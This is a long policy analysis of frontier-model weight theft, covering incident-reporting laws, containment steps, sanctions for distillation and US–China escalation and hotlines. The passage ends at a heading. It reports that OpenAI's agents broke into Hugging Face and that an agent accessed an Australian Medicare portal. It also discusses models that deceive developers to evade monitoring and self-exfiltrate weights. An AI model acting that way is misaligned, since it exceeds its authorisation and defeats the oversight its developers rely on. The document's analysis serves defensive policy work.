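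In the text that AGORA reproduces, the first kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore has to report a theft only once it discovers that the theft has injured or killed someone. If the thief runs the model in private, the developer may never learn that the theft led to the harm.

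Two of the other three kinds of critical safety incident also require actual harm. The last involves a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could cover a theft without an injury only if the developer's own model had carried out or concealed the copying. The 24-hour warning applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover any additional thefts.

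An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, as summarised by the National Law Review, had a broader definition of reportable incidents that included theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights. It would probably have covered this case. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, but that deadline would no longer apply to this theft.

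The EU's Code comes much closer to requiring a report. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu classifies "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. This covers human thieves, and investigators don't have to prove that the weights were transferred. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the process, so the developer doesn't need to identify the thief first.

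A company's lawyers could still question whether a theft counts as a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The Act's *Recital 115*, part of its explanatory introduction, mentions model theft as something developers should protect against, but in a separate sentence from the duty to report. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

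The better reading is that a company that has signed the Code should report the theft. A special deadline for exfiltration would serve little purpose if developers had to wait for some other harm first. But a company that hasn't signed could argue that the Act alone does not require a report until harm occurs. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could eventually require developers to report stolen weights as well. The theft would plausibly count as a substantial incident, since the weights are a developer's most valuable file, but the final rule would also have to treat AI developers as critical infrastructure companies. CIRCIA requires no reports until that rule takes effect.

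### When reporting is optional

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, examined the same state laws after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report even that attack. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the category about deceptive models might apply.

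That category has three conditions:

- The model must have used deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The agents did get around restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it.
- The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and apparently not whether the agents would attack a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
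- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to satisfy, since a limited break-in is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

They point out that these conditions are circular. A government needs information to judge whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, but the company has to report that information only if the answer is already yes. Arnold and Llerena would make the most serious events, including model theft, reportable even when they cause no harm. This suits theft particularly well, because it is easier to establish whether somebody copied a file than whether a model intended to deceive.

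Voluntary reporting also puts the more open company at a disadvantage, because it faces difficult questions about its security that a company that says nothing avoids. A legal duty to report would at least expose both to the same questions.

The usual objection to wider reporting duties is that agencies would receive too many reports. Companies made this argument about CIRCIA, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and also complained that the proposed reports would collect sensitive information from victims. Requiring a theft report for every alarm would cause this problem, since a developer with 1,000 servers might get a false alarm every day. If the developer reported only when two equally good, independent detectors fired on the same server on the same day, it would send a false report about once every 1,000 days. Five such developers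 would send about two a year, which an agency could easily handle.

Companies can also create reporting duties for themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the government within a day about any theft it reasonably suspected, that promise would be legally enforceable. The developer could later withdraw it, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

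### The Medicare portal case

A long time can pass before anyone knows about an incident and can report it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI found out in August, after 44 to 74 of those days had passed, depending on the exact date. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can shorten only the second delay.

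| Deadline after OpenAI learned of the access | Latest report, in days after the access |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 47 to 77 |
| 5 days | 49 to 79 |
| 15 days | 59 to 89 |
| What happened | 84 |

Even with a 72-hour deadline, the Australian government might not have heard of the access for 47 days. If OpenAI learned of the access late in August, a 15-day deadline would have allowed it to report when it did. A five-day limit would have brought the report forward by 5 to 35 days, but better detection could have saved more time than any of these deadlines.

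None of the laws in the earlier table requires a developer to notify a government outside the United States or the EU, even when that government owns the affected system. An AI company's response plan should therefore include contacts for its own regulator and for the owners of systems its agents might reach.

The Medicare case involved unauthorised access by an agent, not a theft of weights, and a single case can't establish how long companies usually take to report. A company may also report more quickly when it is the victim, as OpenAI was when it found the recorder in its conference room. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to report what its own agent had done, which is more embarrassing.

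### Early notice or firm findings

An early report may be misleading. For instance, a government that acted on Fireworks' first public notice might have assumed that the customers' models were safe.

But waiting for firm findings can make them harder to reach. If Hugging Face had waited to disclose its break-in until it could name the attacker, it would have been waiting for information that OpenAI held.

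A government may also hold evidence that the developer lacks. Suppose a developer thinks a theft is 50 per cent likely after a single alarm, and an intelligence agency has an independent clue that is ten times as likely if there was a theft as if there was not. Combining the two raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Neither can do this calculation alone, and the agency may not recognise the clue's importance until the developer reports the alarm.

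An early report can also prompt other companies to save logs they would otherwise delete, and warn other developers who may be facing the same thief. But it is unlikely to stop the copying. At 1 megabyte a second, transferring a compressed copy of Mistral's Large 4 would take 42 hours, well within even the 72-hour deadlines. The developer itself has to block the transfer, and should do so before writing a report.

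Early reports also create risks for the government that receives them. An agency that spends days investigating false alarms will take the next report less seriously, and if the suspected theft turns out to be a faulty backup program, a premature accusation against a foreign state could cause a diplomatic dispute. The developer can reduce both risks by stating in its first notice what it knows and how sure it is, and by leaving out guesses about who was responsible.

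Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a short first notice if a fuller report would interfere with stopping the harm, and send the details once it has resolved the incident. The Code already uses staged reporting. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer first reports the dates, the chain of events, the model involved, the response so far and what information is still missing. The developer updates this report at least every four weeks and submits a final one, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

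By contrast, the state laws say that a developer "may" amend a report when it learns more. A company could therefore send a correct but incomplete report and never add the most serious details. For theft, a brief notice within a day of reasonable suspicion, followed by compulsory updates, would be better than rushing a full report or waiting two weeks to report.

### Lawsuits and leaks

A company that reports a theft creates a document that customers, investors or regulators may later use against it, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing if no law requires the report. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer could therefore lawfully stay silent about the theft in the test case, but might face a fine if it publicly claimed that its weights were secure.

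A 2015 federal law gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that the law expired on 1 October 2025, and that on 12 November Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026. Lawyers are unlikely to encourage companies to share information when the protection might lapse within months. Making the law permanent would be an inexpensive way to get more reports.

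Employees may report a theft when their company does not. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believed that a stolen model could help its new holder build a biological weapon might qualify. To help determine which staff it protects, the law uses a wider definition of an incident, which includes thefts that cause loss of property. The wider definition does not oblige the company to report.

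A developer may also hesitate to report a theft because the report could leak. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request, but a hacker could still steal them. A foreign government capable of stealing the weights may also be capable of reading a state office's email. The report may describe the weakness the thief used before the developer has fixed it, and it may reveal that investigators are watching an account the thief still uses.

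None of the three laws provides a classified channel. A developer that suspects a foreign intelligence service needs a secure line to the FBI or another federal agency and employees with security clearances who can receive the reply. It should arrange both in advance, since clearances can take months. The developer could send the state office a brief notice that omits the technical details and names a federal contact.

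### Whether the recipient can act

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and may pass them to the federal government. However, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand a developer's logs, and a report need only include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The office could not judge from those facts alone how much of a model had been stolen, or whether the thief could run it.

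Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats, and that the federal government will usually have to lead. They also criticise limits on what some states can share from companies' assessments of their internal models. All three laws allow the receiving offices to pass on incident reports, but none sets a deadline for doing so. A developer could therefore report within the required 72 hours and the receiving office could still take days to pass the report on.

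Large developers in New York and Illinois will have to name three contacts and pay towards the cost of running the system. The contacts should help, since CISA and the companies used their 2024 exercise to work out whom to call. The fees could pay for specialists but don't guarantee that the offices can hire them.

The European AI Office has more authority over developers, because the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. But a recall would not affect a copy that a thief already holds. Because the AI Office is a regulator, police and intelligence agencies would still have to find the thief, and the office would need to send them the relevant facts quickly. The AI Act also allows the office to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision.

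New York may be able to close part of its gap without new legislation. The New York State Senate text lets the new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt. A developer might challenge such a rule in court because the legislature chose a narrower definition, so amending the law would be safer.

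## Containing a theft and penalising the taker

In the first few hours of a theft, the developer's staff have to do nearly everything. Once a usable copy has left, containment means limiting what its holder can do with it, which depends much more on governments.

### The first hours inside the developer

Staff should block outgoing traffic first, since no other step protects data that hasn't left yet. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about four hours to send out the 151-gigabyte compressed copy of Mistral's Large 4. Blocking the traffic after one hour would leave the thief with about a quarter of the file, and blocking it after three hours would leave about 70 per cent. Neither partial copy would run, but a thief who still has a way in can come back for the rest.

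Staff then suspend the accounts involved and end their open sessions, because changing a password doesn't always log out an intruder who is already logged in. They disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them running so that investigators can copy their memory. They also replace every password and key the intruder could have read, preferably all at once, because an intruder who notices a gradual replacement can use the remaining ones to create new accounts. They must also replace the keys that partners hold, as the Fireworks breach showed.

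The remaining copies of the model need protection too, because an intruder may delete or alter files before leaving. The developer can freeze all exports, compare the weights in use with a trusted copy, and keep one copy disconnected from every network.

Whether to take the product offline depends on how the weights are being stolen. An intruder who controls the servers that answer customers may be able to send out pieces of the weights in the answers, and only stopping or slowing those servers closes that route. Taking the product offline would not help if the theft ran through one engineer's laptop.

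Pausing a training run is easier to justify, because developers save snapshots as they go and can resume from the last one. The main cost is idle chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. A pause of a day or two costs little compared with the $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train, but a month-long pause would cost $144 million.

Companies such as Anthropic and Hugging Face have already taken some of these steps in ordinary break-ins. Restarting too early can undo this work. OpenAI, for example, resumed its cyber tests only days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Before a team restarts, the developer could require someone outside that team to confirm that the intruder's route is closed.

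### Once a copy has left

A government can try to deny the thief enough chips to make much use of the model. There is a recent precedent for this, though it concerns training. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules cover certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other restricted places. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that they took effect on 19 November, but that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

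In those 90 days, 100,000 H100s could do about 60 per cent of the 5 × 10²⁶-operation training run used as an example earlier. The rule still seems likely to hurt Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing all of it is the worst case, because BIS will consider requests one by one.

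Somebody who only wants to run a stolen model needs far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them could hold an uncompressed Large 4, and two could hold the 151-gigabyte version. A rule about large amounts of compute won't cover a customer who rents 14 chips. It could still limit how many copies the thief runs at once and how much further training they do, which is useful if the main danger is thousands of AI agents attacking at the same time.

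Finding and removing copies has worked against malicious software. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from more than 4,000 American computers under court warrants. A French security company had found a way to make the program delete itself. Weights are data and send nothing over a network, so the FBI would first have to find the disk they were on. Removing public links has a poor record. After Meta's language model leaked in 2023, the company got the code-hosting service GitHub to remove a tool for downloading it, but copies kept circulating.

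Warning and equipping likely victims is more promising, because it doesn't require finding the thief. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, without releasing it to the public. After a theft, a developer could similarly offer the stolen model to software makers, banks and hospitals so that they can look for the flaws the thief is likely to find. Rosen and Covino think limited release helps defenders only if agencies share what it reveals soon enough for defenders to fix the flaws. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to become the hub for this information, with channels to industry at suitable levels of secrecy.

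The government also needs to know what the stolen model can do. It should warn power companies if the model is good at hacking, and laboratories and firms that sell synthetic DNA if it is good at biology. The developer will usually have tested for both. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, argues that such results are well suited to direct sharing with the government, and that companies currently share them when and how they like (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Results from tests with the safeguards switched off would be the most relevant, since whoever holds the weights can remove most safeguards.

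### How quickly a government can restrict a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because it was concerned that military and intelligence organisations in China and other countries might use them. In response, Anthropic disabled access to the models worldwide, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. A lawsuit against the department followed.

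This was a quick way to restrict a model because the government had to deal with only one company and didn't have to identify any users. It was also very blunt. A narrower restriction would have required Anthropic to know which customers worked for the organisations in question. Two days earlier, the company had told two senators about nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, so it had reason to doubt that customers were who they claimed to be.

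The June restriction is a poor guide to how fast a government could restrict a stolen model. It worked because Anthropic held the weights and ran the service. If a thief had already had a copy, the same order would have cut off honest customers, including defenders looking for security flaws, and left the thief's copy running. Before using such an order after a theft, an official should check that the thief still depends on the developer's servers.

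### What the American government can use

| Tool | Who decides | Related case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Justice Department, usually after an FBI investigation | Former Google engineer, convicted in January 2026 | A suspect who stays abroad is out of reach |
| Entity List, which restricts exports to a named company | Commerce Department | Zhipu, January 2025 | Misses some rented compute and new subsidiaries |
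| Trade-secret sanctions | President | Companies linked to the same engineer, October 2026 | Need a finding of knowing involvement or benefit |
| Sanctions under emergency economic powers | President, then the Treasury | An existing order on cyber attacks | May bring retaliation |
| Limits on government purchases | Pentagon and Department of Homeland Security | Alibaba, June 2026; DeepSeek, October 2026 | Directly affect mainly government business |
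| Cyber operations | NSA and the military's Cyber Command abroad; FBI with a warrant at home | PlugX, January 2025 | Can't reach a copy kept offline |

The table omits CISA, which warns and advises companies but can't punish a thief. The NSA also has a defensive role. Rosen and Covino propose extending its existing industry partnerships, on a voluntary basis, to AI developers and their data centres to help them spot intruders.

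Prosecutors must meet the highest standard of proof. A jury convicted the Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. According to Associated Press' *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A case against an unidentified officer of a foreign intelligence service would be much harder than this one, which involved a named employee in California and a year of upload records.

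The State Department imposed the trade-secret sanctions on 19 October 2026, about 34 months after Ding left Google. They covered the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus, three of its affiliates and the start-up Ding had founded. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in the start-up and says it received no warning. The sanctions were imposed under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first used in February 2026. The Act fits stolen weights better than distillation, since a guarded file is a familiar kind of trade secret. But American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer with weak security might have to defend its own conduct.

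Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less proof. BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. BIS could therefore list a suspected taker while investigators were still working out exactly what it had taken.

Britain has similar legal tools but less leverage. Its National Security Act 2023 makes taking a trade secret for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison, so British prosecutors would also have to connect the thief to a state. In March 2024 Britain sanctioned two people and a company linked to a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which it said had targeted members of Parliament in 2021. The sanctions came at least two years and three months after the targeting, which was not much faster than the American ones in the Ding case. Britain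 also has little control over where American chips go, so it would need American help to deny a thief compute.

### The response to distillation

Distillation doesn't give away the weights, but the official response to it is public in unusual detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published similar findings the same month.

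| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic accuses three companies | 23 February | 0 |
| White House memo warns foreign entities | April | 37 to 66 |
| Alibaba-linked campaign begins | 22 April | 58 |
| The campaign ends | 5 June | 102 |
| Anthropic writes to two senators about it | 10 June | 107 |
| Treasury Secretary threatens sanctions | 23 July | 150 |
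| NSA, CISA and FBI publish a joint advisory | 8 September | 197 |

The campaign Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba produced 28.8 million exchanges, about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 accounts. That total is nearly twice that of the three earlier campaigns combined. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba carried on after the April memo. In its letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for AI companies to share information about threats, close loopholes in the chip controls and penalise the companies responsible. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that Anthropic thinks competition law makes such sharing harder.

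NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), came 90 days after that letter and more than 20 months after the distillation began. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the campaigns had gone on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They advised American developers to watch for unusual accounts, share information with other companies, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure could make distillation less profitable, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

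The conduct continued. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted up to August. Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). This period overlaps with the campaign in the June letter, so the two totals can't be added. Anthropic also attributed more than 12 million distillation requests in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, which was not among the six the agencies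 named.

Distillation was still spreading in November. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had moved into mainstream industrial use with the Chinese government's encouragement. The Reuters story, carried by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also describes talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

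The government had apparently still not sanctioned or listed any company for distillation itself. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about this on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including the Treasury Secretary's threat from 117 days before. By June, a committee of several agencies had reportedly found DeepSeek to be a national security risk, but the Commerce Department held off listing it, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

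Other penalties had different grounds. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before Anthropic's letter, and Alibaba sued. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. *Sanctions Update* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, explains that the order was about government data reaching servers in China. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry condemned both that order and the sanctions in the Ding case, and promised "all necessary measures" in response.

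### How good the proof is

Anthropic had strong grounds for treating the larger Alibaba campaign as a single operation. More than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed prompt to draw out the model's reasoning, which independent customers would be very unlikely to do by chance. Linking the operation to Alibaba requires further evidence, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's records.

The agencies' advisory gives the claims more authority, but at least one of its details looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or given the wrong dates. Either way, a company contesting a sanction would challenge this detail first.

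It is also unclear how much distillation helps. The agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' development. Toner says it can speed up or replace parts of training but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, while the agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5.

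Toner's view better fits what has happened to compute. If distillation were the core of Moonshot's work, losing overseas chips should not double the time between its major releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the later refinement of models in the near term, while limits on remote compute affect the large training runs behind new flagships. Sanctions for distillation may still be justified, but officials should not expect them to hold back Chinese AI as much as chip controls do.

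### Whether penalties would deter a thief

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three phases, with clear conditions for lifting the pressure at each:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety.
2. The President declares a national emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. American cloud companies may no longer sell the listed developers compute for training, and the Treasury can freeze the assets of individuals and of the middlemen who run fraudulent accounts.
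3. If the conduct continues, the Treasury blocks the companies themselves, and can penalise foreign data centres that serve them.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommends considering the Entity List. It says the government should assess trade-secret law as a basis for sanctions now, whereas Just Security would leave that law aside at first because it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. IAPS also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop common standards for detecting and blocking distillation. This proposal is the least dramatic and probably the safest, because it would help smaller model providers even if no Chinese company changed its behaviour.

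The case for penalties is that distillers currently have little to lose. They replace banned accounts within hours, and MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new Claude model within a day of its release. But the record of listing companies is discouraging. BIS listed Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, and according to the agencies, the company was distilling American models on a large scale by mid-2026. Just Security acknowledges that listed Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that a rule meant to prevent this was suspended until November 2026. These problems are a good argument for the second phase of its proposal, which would extend to rented compute.

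China can also retaliate, and its most effective option, according to Just Security, would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, since the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths. A threat of sanctions is less credible if both sides expect Washington to back down over minerals, and Washington's decision to hold off on acting against DeepSeek may have suggested that it would.

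Critics add that American developers trained their models on other people's work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs. Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue in American courts, and that the government wants to keep these capabilities out of China's military whatever the developers did. This is a reasonable defence of government action, but it won't win the companies much sympathy abroad. The objection would be weaker against sanctions for stolen weights, because breaking into a guarded system is very different from collecting public web pages.

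A taker who weighs costs and benefits will hold back only if

**chance of being caught and penalised × cost of the penalty > value of the theft.**

If stealing a model saves $200 million in training costs and the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, the penalty has to cost the thief more than $2 billion to deter the theft. Losing access to American chips might cost a large developer that much, but a ban on sales to federal agencies would not. An intelligence service has no sales to lose, so sanctions would barely affect it.

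The phased approach also suits distillation better than weight theft. A distiller has to keep querying the model, so the government can offer to lift penalties when the querying stops. A weight thief needs no further access after copying the weights. The government could demand that the thief delete the copy, but nobody could confirm that no others remained. Penalties would work better if they targeted later use, such as by blocking any company that hosts, sells or builds on the stolen model. Officials could write such an order before any theft, leaving blank only the taker's name and the evidence.

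## Escalating between states

Sanctions and criminal charges are mainly for companies and individuals. A government that believes another state has stolen weights or hidden a large AI project can respond with anything from a private question to a military attack, and it may have to choose before it is sure. The more severe the response, the more harm a mistake can do, from embarrassment over a question to war after an attack.

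### From a private question to an attack

The times in this table are rough estimates, and a government does not have to take the steps in order.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Time it takes | How the other state could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | One credible signal | Hours to days | As an accusation, or as fishing for secrets |
| Shared evidence | Evidence the government can reveal without losing its source | Days to weeks | As a forgery |
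| Demand for inspection | A particular site and a reason to suspect it | About five days with a treaty; without one, months or never | As a pretext for spying on other military work |
| Public accusation | Enough to convince allies | Weeks to months | As propaganda, or as an excuse for trade restrictions |
| Sanctions | Enough to meet the legal test | Months to years | As an attempt to hold back the whole economy |
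| Covert disruption | High confidence about the target and the side effects | Months to gain access, then minutes to days | As preparation for war, or as the work of a third state |
| Overt attack | Near certainty about what the site does and how soon it will matter | Days to weeks, if the armed forces already have a plan | As the start of a wider war |

A private query takes little effort, and an innocent state can answer it. If satellites show rows of cooling towers beside an unexplained building, its owner could invite a diplomat to see that it is a cold store. But a query also alerts a guilty state that somebody is watching. That state can't move 100,000 chips in a week, but it can delete records, and a thief who has stolen weights can close the account that investigators were following. Before their government sends a query, investigators should therefore copy any evidence the suspect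 could destroy.

Governments don't always raise suspected spying with the state they suspect. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after confirming his relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese agent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that neither President Trump nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the matter with China when they met Xi Jinping that month. They may have thought China was certain to deny it, since its foreign ministry had already called the spying claims a smear.

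Shared evidence can persuade people and still be wrong. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite images and played intercepted conversations as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A satellite image of a data centre would be at least as ambiguous, since it can't show what the chips are doing.

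Public accusations tend to come late. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email software, and the United States and its allies blamed China's government 139 days later. Public accusations also make it harder for the accused to back down quietly. When three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, China called the claim groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

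Covert disruption usually buys time rather than ending a project. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Preparing this kind of attack can also be dangerous, because until an intruder in a data centre's network acts, the defender can't easily tell whether they are there to steal a model, see what the site is training or wreck it.

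Most of the forceful steps are useful only against a hidden project, which depends on buildings, power and thousands of chips. Inspectors and missiles are unlikely to reach every copy of stolen weights. After a theft, a government can mainly try to influence what the other state does with the model, and for that it needs a way to communicate with that state.

### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed such a channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to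 set up a channel.

Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
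| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it. The difference could cause trouble if either side later argued that only the most powerful systems count.

A bigger problem is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House text doesn't define the word. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what either side would tell the other.

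According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations, which He and Bessent lead. Both men have access to their leaders, which helps in a crisis. But intelligence officers would first have to report a suspected theft to the trade negotiators, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks when the channel was needed. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

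In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's Russian translation of the speech, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving "its" models. This seems to mean the notifying state's own models, so the channel would be for admitting incidents and warning about them rather than accusing the other side.

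The channel had apparently not opened by then. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased Bessent as saying the countries "are establishing" it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That promise does not confirm that the channel is operating. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue.

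Neither text mentions stolen weights or hidden projects. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the future topics Bessent named were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. How well the channel would fit a theft or a hidden project depends on the case:

- **A criminal group steals an American model.** This fits fairly well, because the stolen model could be used against either country and a warning would help both.
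- **The Chinese state steals an American model.** The United States could send a question, but nothing published obliges China to answer.
- **Either state hides a large training project.** This fits worst. The project may be going exactly as its owner planned, so the owner has no incident to report, and no agreement between the two countries forbids it.

George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that sensitive subjects such as distillation could come up in later meetings, once there was more trust. Before then, officials could make the channel more useful by agreeing on a short list of incidents to report, including the loss of a dangerous model's weights, and a deadline for acknowledging messages.

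### What crisis hotlines have done

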